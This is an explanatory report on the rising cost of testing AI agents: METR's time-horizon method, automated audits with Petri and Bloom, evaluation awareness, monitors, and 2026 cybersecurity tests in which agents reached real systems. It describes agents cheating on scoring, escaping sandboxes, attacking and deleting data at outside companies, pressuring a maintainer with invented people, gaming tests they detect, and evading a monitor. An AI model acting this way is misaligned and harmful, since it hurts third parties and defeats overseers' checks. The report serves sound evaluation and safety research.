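METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, scores agents by the length of the tasks they can complete instead of by a percentage, which means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time.

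The method starts with human baselines. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so a task that three people completed in two, four and eight hours counts as four hours.

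METR then picks a scaffold, using a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Next it fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. If b is 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

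The same curve would put 99% success at tasks of about ten minutes, but METR's data can't support that figure. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with well under 1% of them faulty. METR's whole set has fewer tasks than that. The 50% horizon is useful for following progress, but anyone deciding whether to let an agent manage a company's accounts needs the 99% horizon, which is too expensive for METR to measure.

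A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and was inconsistent on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work unattended.

A full measurement involves about 1,000 runs. These could in theory finish in a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Equipment breaks, tasks turn out to need repairs, and staff have to look for runs in which the agent cheated, for example by satisfying the scoring program without doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them.

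### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes. By early 2026 it had too few that the strongest agents failed. In January it enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. For Claude Opus 4.5, the new tasks lowered the top of the 95% confidence interval from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

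The improvement lasted about a month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards and that METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the enlarged task set as nearly used up. Small analytical decisions also began to matter more. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older ones less. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

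METR's newest results came out on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) tests public models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that the strongest models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

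The models did worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Writing good tests is one of METR's largest costs, and AI can't yet remove it. Epoch AI, another research group, built a test from its own staff's work. Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Tests like these are closer to real jobs, but people have to mark them by hand.

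### The price of a human baseline

Long tasks are expensive mainly because people have to do them first. Suppose a tester wants 100 tasks that take 16 hours each, hires three people per task and pays $100 an hour:

100 × 3 × 16 × $100 = $480,000

If the tasks are ten times as long, the cost is $4.8 million, and each attempt takes one person a month of full-time work. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so if that pace continues, testers will face the higher cost about a year after the lower one.

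These figures leave out the cost of inventing the tasks and checking that they work. They also assume that everyone succeeds. METR uses only successful attempts to measure a task's length, but it has to pay people for failed ones too. If half of all attempts fail, a tester who wants three successes needs six attempts. The METR note calls both building the tasks and timing people on them "super expensive", and says the team did only as much of each as it needed for a solid result.

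METR has mostly dealt with the problem by estimating how long tasks take humans. In January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Whether that matters depends on how the result is used. In the November blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but individual models' horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed attempts as evidence that a task is long raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

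Rough guesses are therefore enough to show that agents are improving quickly, but they are a poor basis for a rule such as "no release above a 40-hour horizon", because a model measured at 40 hours might really be at 17 or 92. The trend is also less certain than it looks if the errors grow with task length. For instance, people who take on the hardest tasks may be unusually skilled, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

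Doubling the time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

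Finding people to compare with AI is also getting harder, whatever the pay. METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, who had to do some of their work without it. Some refused to take part or withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR now considers the trial's method unreliable and thinks it probably understated the benefit. Drug researchers have the same problem when patients already believe a treatment works and don't want the placebo.

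Testers pay for a baseline once and can use it for every model. Spread over 30 models, a $480,000 baseline costs $16,000 per model. But this saving depends on the tasks staying difficult. If models master them within a year, testers may get to use them on only a handful of models near the frontier before having to pay for longer tasks.

### Cheap yesterday, expensive today

The cost of running the models is falling while the cost of the people is rising. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that reaching a given benchmark score gets about 13 times cheaper each year. At that rate, the scores that cost HAL $40,000 would cost about $3,100 a year later and $240 a year after that.

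In a May talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) attributes the rising cost of testing to two simultaneous trends. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do better the more their users spend on running them. Meanwhile, the price of any fixed level of performance falls quickly, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year in Cottier's figures, depending on the test. Studying last year's abilities therefore gets cheaper, but anyone looking for the limit of this year's model has to give it a harder task and a bigger budget, or risk underestimating it.

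The table shows how far the cost of testing the strongest models and the cost of reaching a fixed score can diverge if testers move to tasks ten times longer every year, running costs rise in proportion, and a fixed score gets 13 times cheaper.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the newest test | $40,000 | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Getting the year 1 scores again | $40,000 | $3,100 | $240 |

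The top row is probably too pessimistic, because some of the savings also reach the newest models. Spending more doesn't always improve results. HAL found that letting models reason for longer lowered their accuracy in most cases, and on GAIA one agent scored 57.6% for $1,686 while another scored 28.5% for $2,828. Reporting cost next to accuracy can reveal that kind of waste, but most leaderboards show only accuracy.

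Safety testers can't wait for prices to fall, though waiting is sensible for many other purposes, such as a student's study of how agents fail, which can use last year's model for a few dollars. The difficulty for safety is that the test and the ability it measures get cheaper together. If a model can do something dangerous for $1,000 an attempt, few people will try it. Two years later, at Epoch's rate, an attempt would cost $6, both for testers and for anyone who wants to do the dangerous thing. Cottier thinks thorough and timely testing of the strongest models may cost millions of dollars a year, and argues that without it people will have little warning of what is about to become cheap.

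### Days instead of weeks

More money wouldn't solve everything, since outside testers need the developer's permission to test a model before its release. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, several testers complained about the terms of their access. Some said they now had days with a new model instead of weeks. Testers often share one connection to the model, which limits how fast they can send requests, and they soon reach their usage caps. Realistic security tests are also expensive, as a single unpublished software flaw to test with can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

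Short access limits the number of trials a tester can run. If a tester wants to do METR's 1,000 runs, each run takes five hours and the cap allows ten at a time, the runs alone take 500 hours, or about three weeks. In two days the tester can finish fewer than 100. If none of those shows a particular dangerous behaviour, the tester can use the rule of three to put its rate below about 3%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 clean runs. Spending both days on runs also leaves no time to choose a good scaffold or read the suspicious results, two tasks that take up most of METR's one to two weeks.

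Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers get short windows and tight limits because companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. This seems right, since a large developer could easily raise a rate limit, and a company racing to release a model has an obvious reason not to give a critic two more weeks. Chan also said that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested and that they cheat more, so each run needs more scrutiny just as testers have less time for it.

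Anthropic gave METR deeper access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), letting it see internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence that were missing. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment on the central points, much as they do with DiMasi's confidential survey of drug companies.

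### Paying once for the same test

Much of the money is spent repeating tests. A developer tests its model, a university group repeats part of the work, an auditor pays to test it again, and a journalist may pay a fourth time to check a claim. One researcher's independent reproduction of the HAL tests cost $46,000, slightly more than the original. Reproductions are useful because they catch mistakes and make it harder for developers to exaggerate. But people often repeat a test only because the first team published a single score without the details.

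The EvalEval Coalition wants testers to publish the full record of each run in a common format, which it calls Every Eval Ever. In the Hugging Face post, it argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the shortening methods combined. The coalition is promoting its own project, but the claim is plausible for agent tests, because shortening them cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best, and sharing results can save as much again without dropping any tasks.

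NAS-Bench-101 is a good precedent for sharing results. Researchers spent over 100 years of processor time training many small neural networks, then published the results. Anyone comparing methods for designing such networks could then look up an answer that would otherwise have taken from one to more than 100 hours of computing. This worked because the researchers knew in advance which networks people would ask about, so the same approach can't supply results for a newly released model.

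If testers publish everything, including tasks and solutions, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the scores become a poor measure of ability. METR keeps some of its tasks private for this reason and will run them only where the company hosting the model agrees to store none of the data. Testers can share scores, costs and error counts from private tasks, but others can't check the details.

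Subsidised access, such as free use of a model for outside testers, would help with running costs, but if the developer provides the subsidy, testers will depend on its goodwill even more than they do now. Public money would avoid that, and not much would be needed. A set of month-long human baselines costs $4.8 million, about the same as 90 patients in a phase III trial.

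## Simulated workplaces and automated auditors: cheaper tests and their limits

People do most of the expensive work in an agent benchmark. They build the tasks, complete them first and read the suspicious runs. Other models can do much of this work when the test is about how a model behaves rather than how long a task it can finish. To test by hand whether an AI office assistant would help its manager hide a fraud, somebody has to invent a company, write its emails, set up a working mail system and read everything the assistant does. In an automated audit, one model makes up the company and plays everyone in it, and another reads the record. The company exists only as text, so nobody loses money if the assistant helps with the fraud.

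### An auditor, a target and a judge

Anthropic released a free tool of this kind, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an auditor model turns the description into a scenario. The auditor writes job instructions for the model being tested, called the target, and invents tools for it, such as an email account. It also writes the users' messages and the emails the target finds when it opens its inbox. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the record for deception and other bad behaviour, and researchers read the worst cases.

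In one early series of tests, researchers used Petri to place models in fictional organisations, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden among routine files. Models sometimes tried to report it, even when the supposed wrongdoing was dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspects they were partly following a familiar story pattern, which is a risk with any scenario that reads like fiction. Models have behaved more worryingly in newer simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

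Simulated tools also avoid one danger of a technical sandbox, because no command runs on a real machine. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), researchers deliberately trained a model on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it with another model writing the output of every tool. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. Running the same test with real tools would have required very good containment.

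By January 2026, Petri had 181 scenarios, up from 111 at its launch. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran every target through all the scenarios. Three judges each scored the resulting 362 conversations, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people will trust the results more than if a developer controlled the test. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made Petri a major part of its checks on whether models would sabotage AI research.

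Petri looks for many kinds of bad behaviour, while its companion tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), measures how often one kind occurs. Bloom takes a description of the behaviour, works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and scores the results. The team tested 16 models for four behaviours, including self-preservation, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination of model and behaviour, or 19,200 conversations in total. Even so, designing and generating the tests took only a few days.

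### How far to trust the scores

An automated judge is useful only if it agrees with people. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with them most, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean it ranked the conversations in exactly the same order. The runner-up reached 0.75. With only 40 conversations, the true figure for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.93. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

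A second check tested Bloom on models with known faults. The team instructed ten models to behave oddly, such as by promoting themselves, and hid those instructions from the auditor and judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of them from the ordinary versions. The exception was the self-promoting model, because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

The auditor also affects the score, because a clumsy one may never provoke the behaviour. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) varied the target, auditor and judge in a Norwegian safety test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the target's effect on the score was 0.52, the auditor's 0.28 and the judge's 0.25. The smallest judge rated 44% of the failures that a much stronger judge considered severe as minor or harmless. Two larger judges did so about 10% of the time. A single run on a safe model typically differed from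 the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, so testers have to repeat these audits.

Repeating the scenarios is affordable. Gautam and colleagues count about 717,000 tokens for a Petri run, which seems to cover eight scenarios. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7's prices as $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those prices, one scenario costs between $0.45 and $2.24, depending on how many of the tokens are read and how many written, and all 181 cost roughly $80 to $400. Running the full set ten times would cost $800 to $4,000, less than half the price of testing one agent on PaperBench, though longer conversations would cost more.

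A low score still doesn't show that failures are rare in ordinary use, because researchers choose Petri's scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users encounter similar situations. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

### Re-enacting the 2026 incidents

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a version of its strongest model with fewer safeguards, to vetted users. Anthropic's automated assessment had rated the model's misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and other Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access.

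Anthropic then used an internal version of Petri to simulate these incidents and similar ones at other organisations. In the first group of scenarios, the model being tested had to find a secret piece of text in a hacking exercise, but the exercise was faulty and the only solution was outside the permitted systems, on a simulated internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. The second group gave models ordinary programming jobs that they couldn't finish without testing or breaking the limits of a simulated sandbox.

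| Claude model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The hacking figures come from 150 runs, too few to make the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 meaningful, but Mythos 5 differs from every other model by far more than chance would explain. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across all the re-enactments, although Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often.

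The third scenario was a simplified copy of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs.

Before release, Mythos 5 had looked about as safe as Opus 4.8, but in the re-enacted hacking exercise it did severe harm twice as often. Anthropic had the auditing method before the incidents, but it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the surroundings were real. If someone had thought of this scenario and the model had behaved as it later did, two runs would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem, probably for a few dollars at most.

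Simulations built after a failure help show whether later models repeat it, and Anthropic now runs them before every release. But success on them is weak evidence about new kinds of failure, because the designers knew exactly which failure to copy. Anthropic expects its tests to have other gaps.

General audits can also miss a difference that matters in a particular situation. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks where the right response was to accept failure. Anthropic's audits rated the version without this practice slightly worse, but the difference was within the variation seen between earlier runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake.

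The harm rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the auditor actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with severe harm, the model's written reasoning correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The re-enactments therefore can't show what the model would have done if it had believed everything was real.

To help answer that question, Anthropic took the record of the real Mythos 5 incident, cut it off just before the model committed to its plan, edited the evidence and let the model continue. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of cases, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about as often as before, in some 45% of cases. When a line in the record said outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model always dropped its original route, though in 22% of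 cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Results were less consistent when other models continued from the incident records. Opus 5 held back every time at the decisive point in the Mythos 5 record, but it almost never did in the record of another incident.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness complicated automated auditing from the start. In Petri's first comparison, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, but Anthropic warned that the model often speculated about whether it was being tested, which made precise comparisons difficult. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release.

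The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This misses models that recognise one without writing it down, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that it sometimes did. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.)

Researchers can also show a judge model one test record and one real record and ask which is the test. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) defines the realism win rate as the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly. A test that the judge couldn't distinguish from real use would score about 50%. Ordinary Petri audits of cheating on programming tasks scored 4.6%. The score depends on which real records are used, and models can mistake real conversations for tests. When Kissane and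 colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate real coding sessions for realism, it sometimes confidently labelled them as tests.

The third approach is to look inside the model. Researchers use tools that translate its internal activity into words, then check whether signs that the model is treating the situation as a test are connected to something it chose to do. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found such a connection in 43% of audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, which was released in November 2026. The figures for three other recent models ranged from 32% to 36%.

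The trend extends beyond one company. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models came close to American levels of evaluation awareness in June 2026, after showing almost none a few months earlier. Neo Research made the finding in tests of models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

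Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour much. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than earlier models, with only modest effects on its behaviour. Cheema complains that Anthropic published the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 with little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because readers need to know the direction and size of the effect to judge how far to discount a good score.

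*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on Fable 5.2, the version of the same model for general use. After peralice added a line to one test environment saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. With the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

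*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what most people fear, which is that models behave better when tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its performance substantially, and a correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted it in opposite directions.

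The line added to Fable 5.2's environment mentioned a test, but it also said that the test measured behaviour. These results may be compatible if a model's behaviour depends more on how it interprets a test's purpose than on whether it detects the test. If so, testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score by a fixed amount, because scores can be too low as well as too high.

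### Borrowing from real use

Anthropic made the tests in Petri 2.0 more realistic by rewriting scenarios by hand and adding a filter that sends the auditor's implausible messages back for rewriting before the target model sees them. These changes cut the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. They also made some temptations so inconspicuous that models overlooked them, and good behavior in those cases doesn't show that a model would resist a temptation it noticed.

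Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from products in use. The realism win rate in the cheating audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the target model cheated about as often as before. Dish, an add-on to Petri, goes further by running the test inside the software that surrounds the model in actual use. In general, though, the situations where a failure would do the most harm are the most expensive to stage convincingly.

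Developers can avoid some of the staging by taking a recording of a real conversation, cutting it off just before an important decision and letting the new model continue. The users, files and half-finished work up to that point are genuine. OpenAI has started to track how its models' decisions in safety tests differ from comparable decisions in production, which should show where its tests are misleading.

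Privacy makes this expensive. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, and agents handle company code and emails from people who never agreed to take part in a test. A developer has to work out what users have permitted, remove names and secrets, and restrict who can read the rest. Removing details may also make the case less convincing. Outside testers will usually get less of this material than the developer, or none. Kissane and colleagues drew 25 records from the first author's own programming sessions and a second set of 30 partly from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using these sources makes privacy review easy, but the sample is small and narrow.

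Real traffic also contains only what has already happened. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of including it. A situation that depends on a tool nobody has connected yet won't appear at all. Users give stronger models harder jobs, so last month's conversations may be too easy a test for next month's model. Invented scenarios can cover events that haven't occurred, but only if somebody thinks of them.

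### Monitors and the model's internals

One reply is that tests don't have to catch everything, because a monitor, usually another model, can check an agent's actions during real use and block dangerous ones. It checks actions in situations that actually arise, so nobody has to stage them. A reliable monitor reduces the number of clean trials needed, as separate safeguards do in a nuclear plant.

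Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of three of its incidents. The filters that stop users from hacking with its public models would have blocked all three, but Anthropic leaves them off in cybersecurity tests because they would block the exercise. The monitor in its coding product would have stopped two. Monitors that Anthropic built after the incidents catch the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built them, like the re-enactments, already knowing what had happened.

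Another monitor, which reads records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. But removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, since in another incident the same monitor detected the harm only because the model had written about it.

Monitoring has also found problems in ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes cases during internal use in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks to finish a task. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, so an audit of a few hundred conversations would probably have missed them unless it happened to include the right scenario.

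Studying a model's internals can help when its words are unreliable. In the Mythos 5 incident, these methods gave weak evidence that the model's statements about being in a simulation were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Researchers can also alter the internals, as Anthropic did when it suppressed signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. This tests whether those signs affect behaviour more directly than asking the model does. But the tools that translate internal activity into words can produce made-up details. When Anthropic investigated the incidents, it trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

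## Cybersecurity evaluations that reached real systems

The attacks that Anthropic later re-enacted in simulation began as tests of how well its models could hack. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real companies' systems during such tests, although the testers mostly thought the models were confined to the test environment. The developers have since paused training, searched hundreds of millions of records and begun paying for permanent monitoring. California has sued one of the developers.

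### Why testers switch off the safeguards

A common hacking test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent must break into an artificial network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developer uses the result to judge how dangerous the model could be in an attacker's hands and to decide what protection it needs before release.

Released models come with filters that block hacking. Testers turn these off because, with the filters on, a low score could mean either that the model can't hack or that a filter stopped it. Testers need to know which, because users sometimes get round filters and developers give some vetted security teams versions with fewer filters. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says it disabled some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could really do.

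Testers therefore run the most dangerous version of a model and tell it to attack something before anyone knows what it can do. Only the sandbox and whatever restraint the model learned in training protect everyone else.

But isolation makes the test less realistic. An agent in a sealed sandbox can't look things up online or download tools as a human attacker can, so it may fail at an attack it could carry out in real use, and the developer will underestimate its abilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access for this reason. Its *Incident Report* describes this as common practice at the time.

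Testers also fill their artificial networks with plausible companies and documents. This makes the tests more informative, but an agent that strays onto the real internet may have trouble telling real systems from invented ones. In one of Anthropic's tests, the made-up target had the same name as a real company's website.

### What the agents did

In July, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol when hundreds of agents escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days. The agents also broke into four other services, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI considers the escape and the attacks a by-product of the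 agents' attempts to solve the test.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three attacks on outside organisations, and the company found a fourth in August. In one attack, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and got into a database of real customer or business records. Anthropic later disclosed that the model had also deleted some of those records. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems and exposed a security company's data.

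Anthropic's models didn't have to escape to attack real systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its outside test partner, Irregular, had left the machines with a live internet connection, even though the instructions said they had none. Anthropic at first described the incidents as mainly an operational failure, but by September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real.

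Irregular also ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models attacked real companies. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model changed the internal systems of the company it entered. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. The software developer Willison (2026) notes on his blog that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May. AI developers that hire the same specialist avoid the cost of building their own realistic networks, but one mistake by that specialist can affect several of them at once.

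AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, but not to attack anyone on it. In 10 of 122 runs, they took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

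UK AISI found no resulting harm, though it says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases. Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but that isn't a reliable failure rate because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them.

| Tester | Who was affected | When it came to light | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face and four other services | Within days | Escape from the sandbox |
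| Anthropic | Outside organisations, in four incidents | After up to seven months | Misconfiguration at a test partner |
| UK AISI | People running a public software project; no harm found | Within three days | Deliberate internet access |
| Meta | One company | Meta disclosed it in August | Misconfiguration at the same partner |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it about four months later | Test run by the same partner |

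OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens of other incidents. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some affected government websites in the US and Australia, and that in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. None of the developers has published an estimate of what the victims lost.

### Slow to notice

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were involved, according to Kahn, and California alleges that OpenAI found out only because Hugging Face contacted it. There had been earlier signs. In May, OpenAI's agents had started using a shared internal system to exchange messages, and in early July they caused an outage in that system.

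Anthropic took much longer to find its incidents. It found the first three on 24 July, and the earliest of those had happened in April. The fourth dated from January. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

Part of the reason is that Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test records. Of the 141,006 runs in its first review, six involved an attack on a real organisation. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of one run in ten would have missed them all about half the time.

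AISI was faster. Its agents began misbehaving on 25 July, and three days later its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They ended every run within an hour. However, they were relying on general network monitoring, and monitoring the test itself might have caught the problem on the first day.

Testers can stop at the first failure only if they notice it. Four of Anthropic's runs attacked the same company, and nobody noticed any of the attacks at the time.

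### What the incidents cost

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) on the models it was preparing for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no dollar figure. According to Fortune (2026), the pause also delayed OpenAI's next model, Astra, by some weeks.

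OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments. On 20 September, an agent taking a test of information searching, unrelated to hacking, got past the new restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. This seems to have hurt nobody, but OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and paused their training again. On 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI described resuming this training with stronger containment.

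Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, it had resumed its hacking tests, in-house and at outside partners, and most of the training. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review by staff.

The delays are probably the largest cost, though outsiders can only guess how large. For every $1 billion a year that a developer spends on computing, leaving its machines idle for two weeks wastes about $38 million. OpenAI wasted less than that per billion, because other research and product work kept some of its machines busy. A delayed model also earns nothing until it is released.

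Investigations are cheaper. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing for OpenAI's own investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. METR, which investigated the same attack independently, spent about $400,000 on API credits (payments for using AI models), ten times the cost of all the runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The figure excludes staff time.

Anthropic hasn't published the cost of its search, but the scale of the search gives some idea. After the first review missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. If each review cost ten cents, the total would be $920,000, compared with $48 million for reviewing all 481 million. At list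 prices, ten cents pays for Claude Opus 4.7 to read only 20,000 tokens, and transcripts can be far longer, so the real cost may have been higher. The wider search found no other case as serious as the four Anthropic already knew about.

### Harder tests need secret flaws

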